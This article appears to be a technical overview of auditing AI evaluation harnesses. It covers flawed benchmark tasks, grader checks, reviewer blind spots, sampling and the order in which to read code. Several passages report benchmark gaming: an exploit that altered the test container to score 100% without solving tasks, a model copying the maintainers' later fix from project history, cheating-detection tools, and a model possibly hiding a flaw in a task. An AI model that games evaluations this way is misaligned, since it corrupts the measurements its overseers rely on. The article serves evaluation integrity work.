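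The engineers formed their own opinion from the problem statement, tests and reference solution before they could use the filter's analysis, which made them less likely to defer to it. If they were right, 13% of the filter's flags were false alarms, compared with 30% if the agents and the researcher were right. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, so they may have expected to find something wrong. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 tasks. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called a sound task broken.

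The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1% (about 30). One possible reason is that an overly strict test produces failed attempts for an agent to investigate, whereas a low-coverage test produces passes that look normal. A person can look for what the tests leave out without starting from a failed attempt.

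Nobody examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If one in ten of those is also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. The filter also used records of failures, so it probably missed more low-coverage tests than strict ones. TestJack refuted many passes on this benchmark, which supports this inference.

Pass rates are further evidence that models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, then these models passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the total, even if every task they failed was broken.

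### Finding faulty questions from the scores

BenchGuard and OpenAI's agents look for faults by reading. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the pattern of right and wrong answers instead. They assume that a model's average score captures everything the benchmark can show about its ability. From this they derive the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

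probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability. A more capable model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so models that get one question right should also tend to do better on the others. If the results on one question correlate negatively with the results on the rest, that question may be flawed. For example, a question in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that misunderstood and wrote about actual birds scored better than models that understood the slang.

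The team applied the method to nine benchmarks and had people, in most cases subject experts, check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. The highest share with real flaws in any benchmark was 42 of 50 (84%). *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, incorrectly presents 84% as the result across all nine.

Some of the flaws were in the grading. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". To save the experts time, Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model review 100 GSM8K questions, their answer keys, and several models' responses. Of the questions o1 called invalid, 98% were invalid, but this figure doesn't show how many invalid questions it missed.

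This method could catch faults that a model reading the code would miss, but it needs results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A laboratory with a new internal harness may have results only from a few versions of its own model. The method also can't flag a question that every model passes, because there is no variation to correlate. This can easily happen when a test has low coverage. It also wouldn't expose a fault in score aggregation, since it uses only the individual results.

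Someone also has to act on the findings, and repairs can matter a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after an earlier team corrected the benchmark. But Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers had reacted with mixed enthusiasm because many are reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

### Planted bugs that require outside knowledge

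An AI reviewer can also read code closely without knowing what the code should do. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one bug in each of 15 short Python functions and asked models to review them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in each of five runs.

The next five functions broke conventions from fields such as insurance, tax and aviation. Claude found three of these bugs in all five runs, a fourth in four runs, and the fifth in none. The function with the missed bug estimated interest rates between two known points along a straight line, but bond markets use a logarithmic method. Each time, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted and declared the code correct.

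Zietsman then gave the remaining five functions to four AI tools:

| Subject of the planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity bills | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

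The fuel function swapped two values, requiring 45 minutes of reserve fuel for jets and 30 for piston aircraft instead of the reverse. In every run, Claude stated that the swapped values were the official rule. A reviewer who didn't know the rule would probably take that as confirmation, so this kind of miss is worse than one where Claude doesn't comment on the values.

These experiments are too small to estimate how often AI reviewers miss bugs in real code, and Zietsman chose many of the bugs to be difficult. Small clues in the code also affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-trading bug in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it. In an early version of the interest-rate group, comments in the code stated the correct conventions, and Zietsman removed them because they worked as a specification.

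An AI reviewer of a harness normally has the task specification, so it should be better at finding defects that break a rule written there. But a specification for a medical or financial task may leave out conventions that every specialist knows. If a model wrote the reference solution and the grader without knowing such a convention, another model might approve them because it doesn't know the convention either. A specialist is more likely to notice the mistake, but only by looking beyond the AI reviewer's findings.

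### When a person and a model miss the same defects

Suppose a person misses 30% of the defects in a harness and a model misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 6% (0.30 × 0.20). If the person also misses every defect that the model misses, the two together miss 20%, so adding the model only cuts the undetected share from 30% to 20%. Defects that two checkers miss for the same reason are called shared blind spots.

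Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation r between their misses:

share missed by both = 0.06 + r × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8)

| Correlation (r) | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.7% |
| 0.56 | 16.3% |
| 0.76 (the highest possible here) | 20% |

None of these studies measured r for a person and a model reading the same harness, but an estimate from Anthropic suggests the rough overlap in product code. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so Claude would have missed about two thirds of what they missed. If the same held for a person who misses 30% of defects, about 20% of all defects would get past both the person and the model.

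A reviewer that missed 20% of all bugs, independently of people, would have caught 80% of the incident bugs. But Claude's overall miss rate is unknown, and bugs that survive until they cause an incident are probably harder to find than most. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate. The estimate still suggests that a team should not trust a combined miss rate calculated by multiplying the two separate rates.

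Different models miss some of the same issues. The five models in the BIXBench audit each missed between 11 and 16 of the 24 issues. If their misses had been independent, only about one issue would have been missed by all five, but there were four that none of them matched exactly.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much errors overlap among models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the team's formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation, the three models provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

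Models from different companies still made correlated errors. Pairs of leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Adding weaker open-weight models to the panel made the errors less correlated, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Both studies concern judging answers, so it is an inference that the errors of AI reviewers of harness code are as correlated.

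The overlap could be greater still when the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, as at OpenAI. In tests on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share in human-written code than in AI-written code, especially when it had little time to reason. The gap looks smaller in daily use, where pull request authors act on 46% of its comments on fully AI-written code and 53% of those on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. These figures do not cover deliberate flaws, which the same model could write and then leave out of its review.

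Some evidence suggests that people and models miss different things. The SWE-Bench Pro engineers identified more low-coverage tests than the agents did, while all five BenchGuard models noticed the dropped samples that the BIXBench experts had not recorded. But the benefit depends on whether people judge the models' findings correctly. If a person misses 30 of every 100 defects and the model's misses are independent of the person's, the model catches 24 of those 30 and 6 get through. If the person wrongly dismisses a quarter of those 24 findings, 12 get through.

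The result is the same if the person dismisses none of the model's findings but reads less carefully because a model is also checking, and so misses 60% of defects instead of 30%. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start treating a clean AI review as a guarantee.

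## Executable checks, sampling and the order in which people should read

Executable checks give the same result however tired or trusting the reviewer is. Running a grader on a wrong answer usually takes little time, and if the grader passes it, the reviewer knows something is broken without having to interpret the code. Such checks catch many defects that readers miss, but they can't detect a mistaken idea of what a task should measure. So people still have to read some of the harness, and they need a way to decide which parts.

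### Answers with a known verdict

The simplest check is to run the reference solution through the grader in the real environment. This exposes a grader that rejects everything, a missing package, or a memory limit too low for the solution. Submitting an empty answer, which in a coding benchmark is the untouched starting code, tests for the opposite fault, a grader that gives credit when no work has been done.

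*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 72 tasks in which a simulated user discusses a bug with a coding agent. Before accepting a task, Wu and colleagues run its tests on the original code and on the reference fix. Tests of existing behaviour must pass on both, while tests of the fix must fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. *GameEngineBench* (2026) doesn't count a failure on the starting code as evidence that the grader works if a broken environment caused the failure.

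Running the reference solution is especially useful for AI-written graders, which can reject many correct answers. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote graders for 222 existing benchmark tasks without seeing the reference solutions. When run on 4,993 correct and wrong answers, the graders rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong ones, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones.

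In the detailed records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the false rejects came from graders that rejected every answer to their task. Running the reference solution once through each of these graders would have exposed them all. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had the best overall score in the main comparison, yet about a third of the graders in a separate batch it wrote rejected every answer.

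The models could test their graders before submitting them, but some tried only answers that fitted their own assumptions. In a Django task, GPT-6 Astra confirmed that its grader accepted a fix in `query.py` but never tried a fix in an `__init__.py` file, which the task allowed and the grader rejected. To catch such faults, a team needs correct answers that differ from the reference solution. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, includes 40 tests with alternative solutions, and its graders accepted all of those solutions.

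Known-wrong answers are easy to make by damaging correct ones. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) dropped one added line from a reference patch, stopped a reference script partway through, or corrupted a single output file. A damaged answer can still be correct, so a person judged every case in which the grader's verdict differed from the expected one.

For the delivery grader, changing the count from 412 to 411 would expose the loose tolerance, and deleting a number would expose the skipped check. Replacing "Nord" with an unrelated name would reveal no fault, because the grader correctly rejects it. A script that tried every carrier in the data in its place would find that "Nordsee" passes.

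The wrong answers used to test a grader should also include some that look finished. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research ability, checks that a fabricated but complete-looking submission scores clearly below real attempts. Other wrong answers can attack the grader. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. It worked because the graders ran their tests in a container that the model or its patch could alter, and relied on the output.

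A team can find out whether its test answers are demanding enough by deleting one check from the grader and regrading the answers, a method called mutation testing. If no verdict changes, none of the answers tests that check. Yin and colleagues used mutation testing, along with repeated runs and other checks, to screen the benchmarks' own graders, and excluded 45 of 267 tasks for confirmed faults. In one excluded SWE-bench task, the grader gave full credit when there were no test results to count, much like the invented fix for the empty log.

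### Recomputing the score

A grader may not reproduce its recorded verdict when someone runs it again. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, reran the graders from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, on the saved output of five models. They could regrade 97 of the 108 tasks they used. Of the 102 recorded passes on those 97 tasks, 36 changed to failures. One or two recorded failures per model changed to passes.

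Running a grader five times on the same output always gave the same verdict, so randomness in the grader doesn't explain the mismatches. A difference between the original environment and the one used for regrading might explain them, so someone has to investigate each case. Regrading also repeats any mistake in the grader, so the delivery grader would pass "Nordsee" again.

Besides regrading each recorded pass, Sediqin and colleagues checked whether the model had done the work behind it, whether the model reported its result truthfully, and whether five new runs all gave the same kind of result. Only 19 of 84 passes cleared all four checks. Regrading and repetition alone, which involve no verdict from an AI judge on the attempt, left 34. A pass that fails the repetition check isn't necessarily wrong, since a model may succeed on some runs and fail on others.

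The final percentage should be checked separately, with a short script that reads the saved verdicts and applies the published scoring rule. Whoever writes the script should not have looked at the aggregation code. If the harness reports the best of five runs where the rule calls for their average, the script's score will differ from the reported one. Such a script could also have exposed the penalty in METR's time-horizon code, but only if the person writing it had fitted the curve without a penalty. If a model writes the script, it should work from the written rule, because it might copy a mistake from the existing code.

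Totals are even easier to test. Every task should appear in the results, and passes, failures, crashes and timeouts should add up to the number of attempts. In the earlier retry example, rerunning only the 10 crashed tasks would produce 110 attempts, but the faulty loop produces 140. It also bases the score on 96 tasks when the benchmark has 100. Both mismatches are obvious without reading the loop, provided the harness saves every attempt, not just the last one for each task.

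| Check | Can expose | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Graders that reject everything, broken environments | Tests that accept only one correct approach |
| Empty answer | Credit for missing work | Credit for wrong work |
| Known-wrong answers | Skipped checks, loose tolerances | Errors nobody thought to include |
| Other correct answers | Overly strict tests | Approaches nobody thought to include |
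| Regrading saved output | Recorded verdicts that don't match the grader's | Faults in the grader |
| Separate scoring script and totals | Dropped or repeated attempts, wrong averages | Wrong verdicts, a badly chosen rule |

### A task that passes every check and measures the wrong thing

Suppose the person who commissioned the delivery task wanted to count deliveries that arrived after the promised date, but the model that wrote the task mistakenly counted those that arrived more than three days after dispatch. If the specification, reference solution and grader all use the three-day rule, every check in the table can pass. Even the extra correct answers will follow the wrong rule if their author relies on the specification.

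Passing the basic checks is weak evidence that a task is fair. SWE-bench tasks normally pass the check that Wu and colleagues use, yet OpenAI's engineers found material flaws in 82 of them.

*GameLogicBench* (2026) leaves the final decision on each task to people. Its makers first run a correct solution, an alternative with the same behaviour, a naive one with common errors, and versions that each lack one required ability. Of roughly 200 task ideas, 122 passed these tests and a review by an AI agent. Three people then admitted 72, considering whether each task measured the intended mechanism, suited the benchmark and added variety, so not all of the 50 they left out were misconceived.

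### What a clean sample rules out

Reading a random sample of tasks can show that defects are not very common. If a share p of all tasks has defects, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After finding no defects in 60 tasks, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 5%. A benchmark of 500 tasks could still contain up to 25 defective ones.

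The calculation assumes that the reader notices every defect in the sample. If the reader catches a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to transcripts. To rule out a 5% rate of violations, a person who catches 80% of them must read about 75 transcripts without finding any, and an AI reviewer that catches half must read about 120. If a reader catches about half of defects, like the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment, and finds none in 60 tasks, the defect rate could still be as high as 10%.

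Ruling out low rates takes far more work. By the 3/n rule, a reader who misses nothing must check 300 tasks and find no faults to rule out a rate of 1% or more. In a benchmark of only 500 tasks, about 225 are enough because the sample covers so much of the benchmark. That is still nearly half of the tasks.

The sample also has to be random, unlike the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. Transcripts of 75 attempts at the same five tasks contain much less information than transcripts of attempts at 75 different tasks. Sampling suits only the parts of a harness that come in large numbers. If a harness has just one retry loop, someone has to read it.

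### Estimating the defects that two reviewers missed

When two people review the same code independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 defects, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If 10 defects are half of the total, there are 20:

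estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different defects, so about 4 remain unseen. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is unstable with so few defects. The estimated total would be 24 if the reviewers had shared 5 findings and about 17 if they had shared 7. The reviewers also have to agree on which findings describe the same defect, which can be difficult when the task specification is ambiguous.

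Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the harness contains another 10 defects that neither reviewer could recognise, such as violations of a medical coding convention, their findings will not change, and the formula will still give 20 when the true total is 30. The estimate will also be too low if some defects are just easier to see than others, because both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones. If the reviewers specialise, with one concentrating on graders and the other on run settings, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high.

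### Planted defects as a test of reviewers

A team can measure a reviewer's catch rate more directly by planting defects in a copy of the harness. Suppose someone plants 20, and the reviewer reports 12 of them along with 9 real ones. The catch rate is 60%, which suggests that the copy contains about 15 real defects, 6 of them still hidden. With only 20 planted defects, though, the true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78%, so the copy could plausibly contain from 12 to 23 real defects.

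Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 known cases to measure an AI reviewer's catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. Collecting that many real cases is slow: if 10% of transcripts contain a violation, people have to read about 1,000 to find 100. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to reviewing transcripts, still lists the right sample size for such tests as an open question.

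The type of defect planted can matter more than the number planted. To test their detector for unearned answers, Sediqin and colleagues inserted the correct answer into attempts that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 when the answer appeared without any computation behind it, but only 2 of 45 when the model's own code had written the answer to the file. The combined rate of 46% is far from the rate in either case. A team should therefore report separate catch rates for skipped checks, wrong limits and faulty retries.

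Planted defects may also be easier to notice than real ones. Mohl and colleagues gave some models access to the reference solution to create examples of leaked answers. Many solved the task honestly anyway, so their transcripts showed no clear violation. When the researchers told models to reveal that they had the answer, the AI reviewers almost always flagged the leak, but real cheating is rarely so obvious. Bugs from a team's own past harnesses are probably the best ones to plant, especially if they survived an earlier review. Whoever plants them also has to make sure nobody uses the copy containing them for a real evaluation.

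### Reading transcripts

Transcripts can reveal faults that neither the code nor the test answers show. In one that Mohl and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fixing a Django bug from SWE-bench Verified. It searched the project's history, found the maintainers' later fix, and copied it, including the explanatory comment. The tests could not detect this. Transcripts are a poor place to look for faults in the scoring code, because they record what the model did and not how the harness calculated its score.

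Reading all the transcripts behind Opus 4.6's SWE-bench Verified score would take more than 2,000 hours at ten minutes each. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, warns in its late 2025 guidance, *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If a model cheats in 1 of every 200 attempts, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only about a 39% chance of including a case.

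CAISI recommends that AI reviewers flag suspicious transcripts for people to inspect. It advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, giving them the intended solution, and having them report the message numbers where a person should look. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes how the agency's own tool combines the confidence ratings of several models. CAISI staff then checked every case of successful cheating that the tool reported. By reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted, CAISI also learned that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they were not.

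People should also read some transcripts that the AI reviewers did not flag, because otherwise they won't learn what the reviewers miss. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and weighted the results to account for the uneven sampling. Together, two reviewer models caught about 75% of the cases where people found that a model had improper access to the answer, but 63% of their flags were false alarms.

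For UserSWE, Wu and colleagues spend about one human-day per batch of evaluations reading transcripts and adding new kinds of failure to a checklist, which now has 13 items. An AI agent then applies the checklist. The team also spent 50 hours checking the simulated user's messages across all 72 tasks, or about 40 minutes per task. When a message was unsuitable, they changed the rule, prompt or source material that produced it and generated new messages, so one correction could prevent many later errors.

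### Which part to read first

A team with limited time should read first where an hour is likely to prevent the most hidden error in the score. A rough way to rank the parts is:

priority = chance of a defect × points of the score it would move × chance that no other check notices ÷ hours of reading

In an invented example, one reader has ten hours to review a harness of 500 equally weighted tasks, mostly written by a model. The reader covers about 200 lines of code an hour and needs 20 minutes to compare one task's specification with its tests. Each task has a 15% chance of being flawed, which is close to some of the estimates for SWE-bench Verified. The other numbers are guesses that a real team would replace with its own. The ten hours don't include setting up the executable checks.

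| Part | Hours | Chance of a defect | Points moved | Chance unnoticed, before and after executable checks | Priority before | Priority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run settings | 0.5 | 30% | 4 | 60%, 50% | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| Score aggregation | 0.5 | 20% | 5 | 80%, 20% | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Transcripts, for leaked answers | 3 | 20% | 6 | 90%, 90% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shared grading code | 2 | 40% | 6 | 50%, 25% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
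| One task and its tests | 0.33 | 15% | 0.2 | 80%, 70% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Loop that runs the model | 3 | 30% | 3 | 30%, 15% | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Before any executable checks have been run, the reader should start with score aggregation. A separate scoring script would catch most faults there, so once the team has run one, the reader should start with the run settings instead. Running the reference solution makes the settings only slightly less urgent to read, because that solution can pass under a memory limit that stops other correct solutions. Testing the shared grading code on known-wrong answers also makes it less urgent, so it can be read after the transcripts.

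After the checks, the first four parts take six hours. The remaining four hours are enough for 12 of the 500 tasks. If 15% of all tasks (75) are flawed, the reader will probably find about two of them. Even if all 12 are clean, up to about 22% of the tasks could still have defects.

The loop that runs the model comes last because it is long and its faults often cause visible crashes. Individual tasks rank low because each is worth only 0.2 points, although 75 flawed tasks could together change the score by up to 15 points. The rule values each hour of reading separately, so it can leave a large problem untouched when fixing it would take many hours.

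### When the order changes

Small changes to the guesses can rearrange the middle of the table. If the chance of an aggregation defect is 10% instead of 20%, aggregation's priority after the checks falls to 0.20, below that of the shared grading code. The order of parts this close isn't worth long debate. The run settings are far enough ahead that moderate errors in the guesses wouldn't change their rank.

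Finding a defect should also change the plan. If a reader finds two skipped checks in the first hour with the grading code, the chance of more is higher than they assumed, and it makes sense to continue. Recent changes also affect what to read first. If a model rewrote the grader last night and people had already reviewed everything else, they should read the grader first.

Tasks move much higher in the reading order when they share material. Suppose a model generated the 500 tasks from 10 templates, 50 from each, and reading a template takes an hour. A flaw in one template could move the score by 10 points, which gives the template a priority of 1.05 and puts it second. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 of 37 Terminal-Bench tasks solely because a shared program for reading test output counted skipped tests as passes.

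The number of tasks also affects the reading order. With 20 tasks instead of 500, each is worth 5 points and has a priority of about 1.6, so the tasks come first. The reader could cover all 20, the run settings and the aggregation code in under eight hours, and spend the remaining time on transcripts.

The formula also assumes that the reader is equally good at finding every kind of defect. If a reader tested with planted defects catches 80% of wrong limits but only 30% of skipped checks, the team should multiply each priority by the reader's catch rate for that kind of defect, or find someone else to read the grader.

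### When a team should read everything

Mohl and colleagues argue that very low error rates are probably acceptable in a benchmark. That is reasonable when a laboratory is checking whether one model is a few points better than another, but much less reassuring when the result determines whether a model needs extra safeguards. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model completes at least 10 of 20 dangerous tasks. If the model completes exactly 10 and a grader wrongly rejects one of them, the company will release the model without the safeguards.

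Sampling is also weak protection against deliberate interference. If a model hid a flaw in one of 500 tasks, a random sample of 60 would include that task only 12% of the time. The priority rule could be worse, because a model that knew the rule could put the flaw in a part nobody would read.

Ten hours is too little to read 500 tasks properly, since it allows only 72 seconds per task. At 20 minutes each, the tasks alone would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for one person. That is a lot for a routine comparison of coding models, but modest next to the cost of developing a frontier model. A dangerous-capability test with 20 tasks would take less than a day to read. The team would also have to read every later change to the harness, including any fixes made the night before a release.
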